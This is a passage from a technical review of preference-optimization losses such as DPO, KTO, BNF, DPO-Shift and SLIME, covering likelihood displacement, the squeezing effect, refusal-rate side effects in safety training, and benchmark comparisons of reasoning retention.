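The displacement was harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but the model could still agree by writing "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When the tokens had similar meanings, however, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

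Earlier papers attributed displacement to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. None of these can fully explain displacement if one prompt and two tokens are enough to cause it.

### Why similar answers fall together

A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Every logit depends on the same hidden embedding, so an update that changes it to adjust one token's logit also changes the logits of all the others.

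DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Suppose training changes only one number in the hidden embedding, and that the matching entries in the unembeddings are −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training raises the hidden number. If it rises by 1, the logits change like this:

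| Token | Unembedding entry | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. (Training also changes the unembeddings, which this example keeps fixed.)

The probability of "No" falls because of the shared hidden embedding. If DPO changed the logits directly, it would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave "Yes" unchanged. The probability of "No" would then rise, so displacement could not happen here.

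For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Writing $S_w$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and $S_l$ for the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

A high score predicts that lowering the probability of the rejected answer will also lower that of the chosen answer. In a test on UltraFeedback, the pairs were ranked by score, and models were trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring set.

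Edit distance, which measures how much of one text must change to produce the other, did not predict displacement. In almost every set ranked by edit distance, the chosen answers became more likely. This complicates the usual explanation of why DPO struggles with near-identical answers, although UltraFeedback's answers come from different models and probably include few pairs that differ in one token. In high-CHES pairs, the rejected answer also tended to be longer than the chosen one. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected answer adds more to the first term of the score.

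Displacement does occur on near-identical pairs. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes training models to call software tools, where a rejected call might differ from the correct one only by an extra argument. DPO lowered the log-likelihoods of both the correct and rejected calls. The paper used KTO for its final models but plotted these log-likelihoods only for DPO, so it does not show whether they also fell under KTO.

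### A model that stopped refusing

Razin and colleagues then looked for displacement in safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two answers to each request, and used a separate model to label each answer as a refusal or not. They then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals.

For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals. A reward model ranked them, so DPO lowered the likelihood of one refusal in favour of another, as with "Never" and "No". On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test requests.

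Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs in which both answers complied, lowered the refusal rate. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Filtering stopped working when Razin and colleagues kept more than about 15 per cent of the pairs, so developers would need to discard most of such a dataset.

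Single labels could avoid this problem. A checker that labels each answer separately would mark both refusals as good, so a single-sample loss would not lower the likelihood of either. But if developers make their labels by splitting pairs, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for KTO, the losing refusal is labeled bad and the problem returns. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO and left such losses to future work.

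They also point out that DPO has improved many models' general instruction-following, so displacement is probably often benign there. It is more dangerous in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few answers to a problem are correct, which leaves fewer harmless outputs that could gain the lost probability.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second cause of displacement, which requires neither a shared embedding nor a pair. With a softmax, training that lowers one token's log-likelihood raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability. Likely tokens' logits rise a lot and unlikely tokens' logits barely rise, so the unlikely tokens can end up less probable than before.

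The table shows this for a vocabulary of "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Each row gives the probabilities after one update against a single token, with a step size of 1.

| Token pushed down | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| "yes" | 0.537 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| "no" | 0.858 | 0.076 | 0.065 |
| "maybe" | 0.788 | 0.190 | 0.022 |

Pushing down "yes", the most likely token, raises the probability of both other tokens. Pushing down "no" also lowers "maybe", even though nothing in the data suggests "maybe" is wrong, and all of the lost probability goes to "yes". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the most likely token other than the one pushed down always gains probability, and find that squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the token being pushed down is already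 unlikely.

For small updates, both tendencies follow from one condition. Another token $k$ gains probability only if

$$\pi(k) > \sum_t \pi(t)^2 - \pi(\text{bad})$$

The sum is 0.51 in this example. If "maybe" is the bad token, the threshold is 0.51 − 0.09 = 0.42, so "no", which has a probability of 0.245, becomes less likely. If "yes" is the bad token, the threshold is negative and every other token gains probability. The threshold is higher when the distribution is peaked, because the sum is larger, and when the bad token is unlikely, because less is subtracted from the sum.

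The condition also helps explain why it matters who wrote the answers. A token sampled from the policy has, on average, a probability equal to that sum, so the average threshold is zero. Answers written by people or other models contain more tokens that the policy finds unlikely, and pushing those down has a stronger squeezing effect. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found when they trained a model only on its own fresh mistakes: its token choices stayed almost as varied as before.

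### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in six Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-likelihoods of many kinds of answers to 500 of the prompts, including reworded versions of the chosen and rejected answers.

During SFT, the probability of the chosen answers kept rising, while the probability of similar texts rose at first and then fell. During DPO, the probability of every answer measured fell. The rejected answers fell fastest, followed by their rewordings, and the chosen answers fell more slowly than their own rewordings.

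Ren and Sutherland looked for where the probability had gone by measuring the model's most likely token at each position, given the prompt and the chosen answer up to that point. Over eight passes of DPO, the total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. During SFT, the log-likelihood of the chosen answers had risen only from about −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

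Their remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push them down, which weakens the squeezing. At that stage, before any DPO, the model was slightly worse, with a win rate of 47 per cent against the usual recipe whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO, its win rate was 69 per cent according to ChatGPT and 60 per cent according to Claude. After six passes, these rates had fallen to 67 and 54 per cent.

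*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same cause in models that handle images and text. When the rejected answer is easy to recognise as bad, DPO's loss is small, but DPO's weight often fails to suppress the gradient on that answer. The paper attributes the squeezing to this uncontrolled negative gradient, not to preference training as such.

### Single-sample losses are exposed too

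Squeezing requires only a negative gradient, so any loss that lowers the likelihood of bad answers can cause it. In DPO, the good answer in each pair gives some protection, which is missing when a loss trains on a bad answer alone.

In the three-token example, suppose "maybe" is the chosen answer and "no" the rejected one. Raising the log-likelihood of "maybe" lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Lowering the log-likelihood of "no" raises the other tokens' logits in the same proportion, so these side effects cancel. With a step size of 1, and leaving out DPO's weight, the probability of "maybe" rises from 0.090 to 0.245, "no" falls from 0.245 to 0.090, and "yes" stays at 0.665. Training on a single record that labels "no" as bad instead raises "yes" to 0.858 and lowers "maybe" to 0.065.

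The cancellation is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. After that token, the preceding texts no longer match, so DPO still squeezes long answers even though it trains on pairs. A single-sample loss can get the same cancellation at the first difference if both answers are in the batch with equal weight, but not if each prompt has only one answer.

Displacement through the hidden embedding doesn't need a pair either. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", training on "No" alone would not move the hidden number, because the probability-weighted average of the unembedding entries is already −1. The pair moves it only because the loss penalizes "Never", so a single record that labels "Never" as bad would lower "No" and raise "Yes" just as the pair did.

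The fading weights in KTO, BCO, NPO, TOPR and BNF limit the damage by making the push smaller, but they don't change how it divides probability among the other tokens at a given position. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses an update that minimises a wrong token's probability instead of its logarithm, which also makes the push fade as the token becomes rare. The most likely alternative still gains the most, and the paper warns that less likely but valid lines of reasoning gain almost nothing.

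The only direct evidence for KTO is a remark about the learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that when the rate is too high, the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable answers both decline. Ideally, only the rewards of undesirable answers would fall, while those of desirable answers would stay flat or rise. KTO needs a higher learning rate than DPO, so developers have to raise it without causing this decline. The paper doesn't report how far the rewards fall or the learning rate at which the decline begins. The nearest parallel is the fall in correct solutions that Le Roux and colleagues saw when good answers carried little weight.

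### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce displacement by multiplying the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho_w - f\,\beta\rho_l\big)\big]$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and both log-ratios have fallen to −20. In DPO, the two terms cancel, so the shared fall doesn't change the loss. With $f = 0.95$, the expression inside σ is −2 + 1.9 = −0.1, so the loss rises slightly when both answers lose probability together. With $f = 1.05$, the expression is +0.1, and the policy can lower the loss by making both answers less likely. Yang and colleagues tried 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

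They prove that, after one step, the chosen answer's log-likelihood exceeds its value under DPO by (1 − $f$) times a measure of how closely the gradients of the two answers align. The gradients pointed in broadly the same direction in 71.4 per cent of a sample of UltraFeedback pairs, so for most pairs a smaller $f$ keeps the chosen answer's log-likelihood higher. A smaller $f$ also narrows the gap between the two answers. At $f = 0.5$ the model ranked fewer pairs correctly than DPO did, but at 0.95 its accuracy was almost the same.

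The effect on likelihoods is large. On chosen answers from the test set, Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 18.996 for DPO and 4.475 for DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower values mean the model assigns the text a higher likelihood. These perplexities correspond to average log-likelihoods of −2.94 and −1.50 per token.

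The benefit for answer quality is much less clear. Yang and colleagues tested 16 settings on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers scored out of 10. Some of the settings changed $f$ during training.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
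| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO on Llama, but only three did on Qwen. With so many settings and so few questions, the best one could beat DPO by chance. DPO-Shift won more clearly in a separate comparison when $f$ was close to 1. But the judge in that comparison was given the dataset's reference answer and had to consider how close each model's answer came to it, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

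### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add separate terms to protect each answer. Their loss, which has no reference model, is the sum of three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_w &= -\lambda_w \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \\
L_l &= \lambda_l\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\Big[\text{softplus}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta\big)^{p}\Big] \\
L_{\text{dist}} &= \lambda_d\, \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)
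\end{aligned}$$

The first is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answer. The second penalizes low probabilities for each token of the rejected answer. It uses softplus, a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With the paper's settings of δ = 1.25 and $p$ = 2.5, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_l$ is 0.04 for a token with a probability of 0.9, 0.4 at 0.29 and 21 at 0.01. Training can still lower a rejected token's probability, but the penalty rises faster as the probability falls.

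The third part widens Δ, the gap between the two answers' average log-likelihoods per token. It has no effect once Δ reaches $m_h = 1.5$, whereas DPO's weight only approaches zero.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models on UltraFeedback. The Arena-Hard scores are win rates against the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B.

| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
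| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME had the highest MT-Bench score on every model. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher than SLIME on Llama, and the error ranges of the two methods overlap on all three models. SimPO's score of 0.7 with Gemma suggests that its hyper-parameters suited that model badly, since Afanasyev and Iov used the same ones for every model. They take SimPO's poor results as a sign that it made good answers less likely, but benchmark scores alone can't establish that.

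Removing the chosen-answer term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop of any ablation. Removing the floor lowered it to 5.74. Both terms work on one answer at a time, and only SLIME's third term needs a pair. Afanasyev and Iov removed the third term's hard and soft margins one at a time but never removed the whole comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of SLIME's benefit would remain on unpaired data. SLIME also has seven settings to tune, which makes it far more complicated than DPO.

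### Other repairs

In a small simulation, *Rethinking DPO* found that DPO drove the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers to zero. DPOP's penalty kept the chosen answer's probability from falling but didn't raise it. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer gave better results, as did BDPO, the paper's own method.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty applies a function $f$ to the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The paper proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if $f$ is lowest at a ratio of 1 or more. The usual function for the KL divergence, $t \log t$, is lowest at 0.37, so it fails the condition. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and was competitive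 with DPO on standard benchmarks. But meeting the condition does not guarantee resistance to displacement, and the proof concerns the best possible policy, not the training steps toward it.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) looked at individual tokens and found that a significant part of displacement comes from a few outliers whose probabilities drop sharply. Its regularisation term uses these unlikely tokens to reshape the reward. With this term, DPO kept the chosen answers at about their original likelihood. The changes in individual tokens are therefore worth measuring, as well as the total for an answer.

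### What BNF changes

Mao and colleagues measured how training with BNF and three pairwise losses (DPO, IPO and SimPO) changes log-likelihoods and logits. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each trained model on 1,000 prompts from WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users. The models answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Mao and colleagues compared the log-likelihoods and logits of those answers under the trained model and the reference model.

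BNF changed the log-likelihoods least, both in total and after dividing by length. SimPO changed them most. But BNF moved the logits further than DPO and IPO did. Many of BNF's answers combined large logit shifts with very small log-likelihood shifts, which the other methods' answers did not.

BNF's logit shifts were also spread more evenly across tokens than those of the other three methods, so more of its tokens contributed to the change. Mao and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if four tokens all shift by 1, and 0.75 if one shifts by 4 and the others don't move.

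Mao and colleagues sorted DPO's token log-likelihood shifts into ten equal groups, from most negative to most positive, then checked which groups the other methods' tokens would fall into. BNF had more tokens in the middle groups and fewer at the extremes. SimPO's tokens were concentrated towards the two ends, and IPO's were spread much like DPO's. They attribute BNF's result to its fading gradient.

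If outlier tokens cause much of the displacement, this pattern should help BNF, but these measurements don't test that directly. Each model was scored on answers it had just written, not on the chosen and rejected answers from the training data. A small shift therefore means that BNF stays close to the reference model when it writes, much as a low KL divergence would. The size of the shift doesn't show whether chosen answers lost probability.

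### How logits move without changing probabilities

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because the extra factor of $e^3$ cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Mao and colleagues suggest that BNF raises all the logits at a given position by the same amount.

The BNF loss does not itself push the average logit up. Its gradient on a token's logit is proportional to the policy's probability minus the target probability. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the gradients at each position sum to zero. If training changed the logits directly, increases in some would be offset by decreases in others, and the average would stay the same. This is also true of SFT, DPO and any other loss that depends on the logits only through the softmax.

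A uniform rise has to come through parameters that the tokens share. Suppose the unembedding entries of three tokens are 12, 11 and 10, and training widens the gap between the first and last tokens by adding 0.1 to the hidden value that these entries multiply. The logits rise by 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so their average rises by 1.1 while the gaps between neighbouring tokens grow by only 0.1. No loss of this kind corrects the average, because shifting all the logits equally does not change the probabilities. AdamW, the optimiser Mao and colleagues used, can add to the drift because it rescales each parameter's update separately, so updates that should cancel may no longer do so.

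These mechanisms could affect every method in the comparison, and Mao and colleagues don't explain why they would be stronger in BNF. They say only that a uniform increase may be the cause.

Near-certain tokens could produce the same pattern without a uniform rise in logits. If a token has a probability of 0.99 and its logit alone rises by 3, its probability becomes 0.9995 and its log-likelihood rises by less than 0.01. Greedy decoding selects the most likely token at every step, so the test answers probably contain many tokens like this. Subtracting the average logit at each position would distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove a uniform shift but not a rise in one token's logit.

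### Small shifts and reasoning

Mao and colleagues propose that BNF's small log-likelihood shift helps preserve the reference model's reasoning, and that SimPO's large shift explains its weaker scores. Comparing four methods isn't enough to establish this, and IPO doesn't fit the pattern, since it shifted log-likelihoods more than BNF did but scored higher on both GSM8K and CRUX with the same base model. A better test would be to train a model with each method until the shifts were equal and then compare the models' reasoning.

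Mao and colleagues benchmarked KTO but left it out of their log-likelihood and logit analysis. It would have been the most useful comparison, since it also trains on single labels and kept reasoning scores high on Llama 3. The nearest substitute is Jung and colleagues' KL comparison, in which KTO stayed close to the reference model but BCO did not. Training on single labels therefore doesn't by itself keep a policy close to the reference model.

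## Answer quality and reasoning compared with DPO

In the first published tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on the same data, most clearly in mathematics. In later comparisons, DPO usually beat KTO on chat, and BNF scored close to DPO. The ranking changes with the base model, learning rate and label quality.

### KTO's first results

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the seven Pythia and Llama models from their test of human-aware losses, again with GPT-4 as the judge. KTO was competitive with DPO at every size when both methods followed SFT. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

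Answer length probably explains part of the Llama result. DPO without SFT made answers much longer, and the models rambled and invented extra conversation turns. KTO kept answers at about their original length. The Llama result is good evidence that KTO can work without SFT on large models, but weaker evidence that it beats DPO in the usual pipeline, where SFT comes first.

KTO's lead over DPO was wider with human judges than with GPT-4. On prompts from the OpenAssistant conversation dataset, human judges preferred the answers of a KTO-trained Mistral 7B to the dataset's own answers 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2 per cent for KTO and 60.0 per cent for DPO. The difference was statistically significant only for the human judges, although they made just 214 comparisons for each method.

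The largest difference appeared when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-SFT on UltraFeedback.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 6.4 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 7.8 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 12.5 | 31.2 |

KTO led DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K and 8.5 on BBH, but trailed by 5.3 on TydiQA. The two hardly differed on MMLU (exam questions) or HumanEval (short programming tasks). DPO's scores stayed within about 2 points of SFT's on every benchmark, so DPO changed the model little. A stronger DPO run might have closed some of the gap.

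The learning rate did not obviously favour KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate for every method, although they recommend 2 to 10 times that rate for KTO. KTO's lead is also not explained by the doubling of its records when the pairs were split, because a version with only one answer per prompt still scored 50.0 on GSM8K.

### BNF against tuned baselines

Mao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and used preference pairs that Meng and colleagues had made from UltraFeedback prompts using a reward model. Meng and colleagues, who had no stake in BNF's success, had also carefully tuned the competing methods, including DPO and KTO, and released the trained models. Mao and colleagues tuned BNF themselves.

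The table shows length-controlled win rates on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o-mini, and accuracy on GSM8K. The last column shows each method's average change from the starting model on four reasoning tests: GSM8K, the hardest problems in MATH, CRUX, and a corrected version of MMLU.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Average change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 33.9 | 78.5 | |
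| | DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | −4.7 |
| | IPO | 50.1 | 79.9 | +0.6 |
| | SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 | −8.9 |
| | KTO | 45.4 | 78.8 | +1.4 |
| | BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 19.2 | 42.7 | |
| | DPO | 29.8 | 42.2 | −1.0 |
| | IPO | 25.4 | 35.8 | −1.6 |
| | SimPO | 36.0 | 33.7 | −3.8 |
| | KTO | 27.8 | 42.6 | −0.8 |
| | BNF | 35.2 | 39.7 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 54.9 | 87.9 | |
| | DPO | 77.3 | 88.5 | +0.2 |
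| | SimPO | 72.6 | 87.7 | −1.3 |
| | BNF | 77.5 | 88.0 | +0.7 |

On Llama, DPO produced the best chat answers and KTO preserved the most reasoning ability, with BNF in between on both. On Mistral, BNF beat DPO by 5.4 points on Arena-Hard, but its GSM8K score fell by 3.0 points, compared with 0.5 for DPO. On Gemma, BNF and DPO were level. The table has no KTO result for Gemma because Meng and colleagues had not released a KTO model for it.

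### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability a model loses during alignment training. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's scores before and after training, using tasks that the preference data do not target. The tax from the same loss function can vary by model. On GSM8K, DPO lowered Llama's score by 8.0 points and Mistral's by 0.5, but raised Gemma's by 0.6.

Mao and colleagues attribute the tax to overfitting to preference data. But a lower score does not always mean worse reasoning, because a model can solve a problem and then write the answer in a form the scoring program does not recognise. Li (2026) gives an extreme example in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* Before any further training, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 10.7 per cent on GSM8K under strict format rules and 62.9 per cent under looser ones. Mao and colleagues report only one accuracy figure per test,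 so part of DPO's loss on Llama could come from formatting.

The BNF paper bases its claim that BNF has the lowest alignment tax on each method's average rank across eight measures, where BNF comes first on all three models. But half of the measures are chat scores, which don't measure this tax, and each of the two chat benchmarks counts twice because it has two scores. On Llama, the average rank is 2.9 for BNF, 3.8 for DPO and 4.1 for KTO. If each benchmark counts once, using WildBench's score and Arena-Hard's length-controlled win rate, the Llama averages become 3.0 for BNF, 3.2 for KTO and 4.7 for DPO.

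Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On Gemma, the MMLU scores of all the methods, from first place to last, fall between 72.6 and 72.8. On Llama, seventh and eighth place on GSM8K are 10 points apart. The average changes in the table are a more direct measure. KTO's average did not drop on Llama, and its drop on Mistral was about the same as BNF's.

### Preserving reasoning or training less

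KTO may have done better on reasoning with Llama simply because it changed the model less. It raised the Arena-Hard score by 11.5 points, compared with 20.9 for BNF and 26.5 for DPO, and the average change in reasoning ranks the three in reverse, with KTO highest and DPO lowest. If this explanation is right, a developer could get the same result by stopping DPO early.

Other rows show that the size of the chat improvement does not determine the loss in reasoning. On Llama, IPO and SimPO reached similar Arena-Hard scores, 50.1 and 52.2, but IPO's average reasoning score rose by 0.6 points while SimPO's fell by 8.9. On Mistral, BNF gained 16.0 points on Arena-Hard and KTO only 8.6, but both lost an average of 0.8 points in reasoning.

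A fair test would compare the methods at an equal KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers would train each method at several strengths by varying β, the learning rate or the number of steps, then measure the KL divergence on answers that each policy writes to the same prompts. They would compare reasoning scores between policies with equal divergence. If DPO kept its GSM8K score near 78.8 at the same divergence as KTO, KTO's advantage would come only from changing the model less. A drop of several points would mean that KTO helps preserve reasoning in some other way. The prompts should include mathematics, because two policies can diverge equally from the reference model on chat but by very different amounts on calculations.

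Gorbatovski and colleagues came closest to this test. For each of eight losses, they searched at least six values of β and four learning rates, and plotted chat quality against KL divergence. On Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise losses produced higher quality than pointwise ones, though the confidence intervals overlapped. They did not plot reasoning against KL divergence, so the alignment tax has not been tested this way. In separate mathematics tests with Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, pairwise losses matched or outperformed pointwise ones.

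KTO was not among the eight losses, but one of them, APO-Zero, is nearly the same. With both weights at 1 and the reference point at zero, KTO's losses on a good and a bad answer add up to

$$\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\rho_w)\big] + \big[1 - \sigma(-\beta\rho_l)\big] = 1 - \sigma(\beta\rho_w) + \sigma(\beta\rho_l)$$

Without the constant 1, this formula is the same as APO-Zero's, apart from any difference in how the two handle length. After tuning with Llama 3.1 8B, APO-Zero scored 17.3 on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 19.0, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 3-billion-parameter model, APO-Zero won 92.6 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 91.2 per cent. The four pairwise losses averaged 20.1 on Arena-Hard and the four pointwise losses averaged 15.3, so APO-Zero's score was high for a pointwise loss. Careful tuning may therefore bring a loss like KTO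 close to DPO on chat.

### Preference training under domain shift

Developers often train a model on one kind of text and deploy it on another. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a source domain and tested them on that domain and a different target domain. For summarisation, the source was Reddit posts and the target was news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a reference summary.

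The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, first on Reddit posts and then on news articles. For the last row, a larger Llama model wrote new summaries of the news articles. The new summaries were the preferred answers, and the originals were the rejected ones.

| Data for SFT | Data for preference training | SFT only | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 59.6 / 36.1 | 81.1 / 51.1 | 89.9 / 58.1 |
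| Reddit and news | Reddit | 61.6 / 57.3 | 60.9 / 55.4 | 87.7 / 68.5 |
| News | Reddit | 66.2 / 54.9 | 65.1 / 56.4 | 67.8 / 56.8 |
| Synthetic news | Synthetic news | 95.7 / 83.4 | 95.4 / 83.0 | 95.8 / 78.5 |

With Reddit data alone, both methods did far better on Reddit posts than on news articles, by 32 points for DPO and 30 for KTO. Learning without pairs therefore did not make KTO much less specialised. In the second row, KTO's gap is only 5.5 points because KTO left the SFT model almost unchanged. This small effect was an advantage in the last row, where DPO lowered the score on news articles by 5 points and KTO barely changed it.

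The learning rates make this comparison unfair to KTO. Karouzos and colleagues used 8e-7 for KTO and 1e-5 for DPO on Llama, so DPO's rate was 12.5 times as high, although the KTO paper recommends giving KTO the higher rate. The first row shows that KTO could still change a model substantially at 8e-7, so the low rate does not fully explain the result.

KTO got its best results in safety training. The models learned from pairs of answers to requests about cybercrime, and a moderation classifier then checked their answers to requests involving violence. Without SFT or synthetic data, 76.5 per cent of OLMo 3 7B's answers passed the check after KTO and 58.1 per cent after DPO. In another run, SFT on synthetic safe answers brought the pass rate to 95.6 per cent. DPO on the same data then cut it to 63.1 per cent, while KTO kept it above 95 per cent. The rate may have stayed high after KTO because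 KTO again hardly changed the model.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary. They sampled 16 summaries per prompt and subtracted the average similarity in meaning between them from 1. The result was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. Training on synthetic news data lowered it to 0.07 or 0.08 for all the offline methods, including KTO, so using single labels did not prevent the loss of variety. About a tenth of these summaries used a fixed pattern of phrases, such as "The article discusses", copied from the larger model.

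### The same settings at four model sizes

Li instead made the comparison fair by giving every method the same code, optimiser and learning rate. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, while SFT used the official solutions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
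|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |

KTO and DPO scored within about 2 points of each other up to 3 billion parameters, and DPO led by 3.6 points at 7 billion. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, SFT went from best to worst of the trained methods, while SimPO, which is not in the table, went from worst to best. Some of this reversal is due to format, since SFT at 7 billion parameters produced many correct answers in the wrong form. KTO followed the required format least well of the preference methods, so format may also account for part of DPO's lead over KTO at this size.

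The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Li checked whether LoRA caused the reversal by running SFT, DPO and SimPO with and without it at 3 billion parameters, and found little difference, but had no comparable check at 7 billion.

Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 preference losses, using five random seeds for each. KTO averaged 50.5 per cent and DPO 49.8. No loss was significantly better than DPO, so Li concludes that the choice of loss matters little. The test was too weak to fully support that conclusion, because scores for the same loss typically varied by about 2 points between seeds and a correction for multiple comparisons set a strict threshold for significance. Even ORPO's average lead of 4.1 points over DPO was not significant.

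The methods scored almost the same outside the training task. On MATH, KTO scored 26.6 and DPO 26.5. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, every method's average stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. The mathematical training therefore caused no visible loss of general ability (an "alignment tax") and no general improvement.

### Why the rankings conflict

**Learning rate and other settings.** KTO's developers recommend a higher learning rate than DPO's, but Li used the same rate for both methods, and Karouzos and colleagues gave KTO the lower one. Tuning can matter more than the choice of loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added a tunable β to ASFT, a pointwise loss, its win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 43.4 points. Splitting preference pairs into single examples for KTO doubles the number of records, so Liu and colleagues, who developed the humanline losses,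 doubled KTO's batch size to give both methods the same number of steps.

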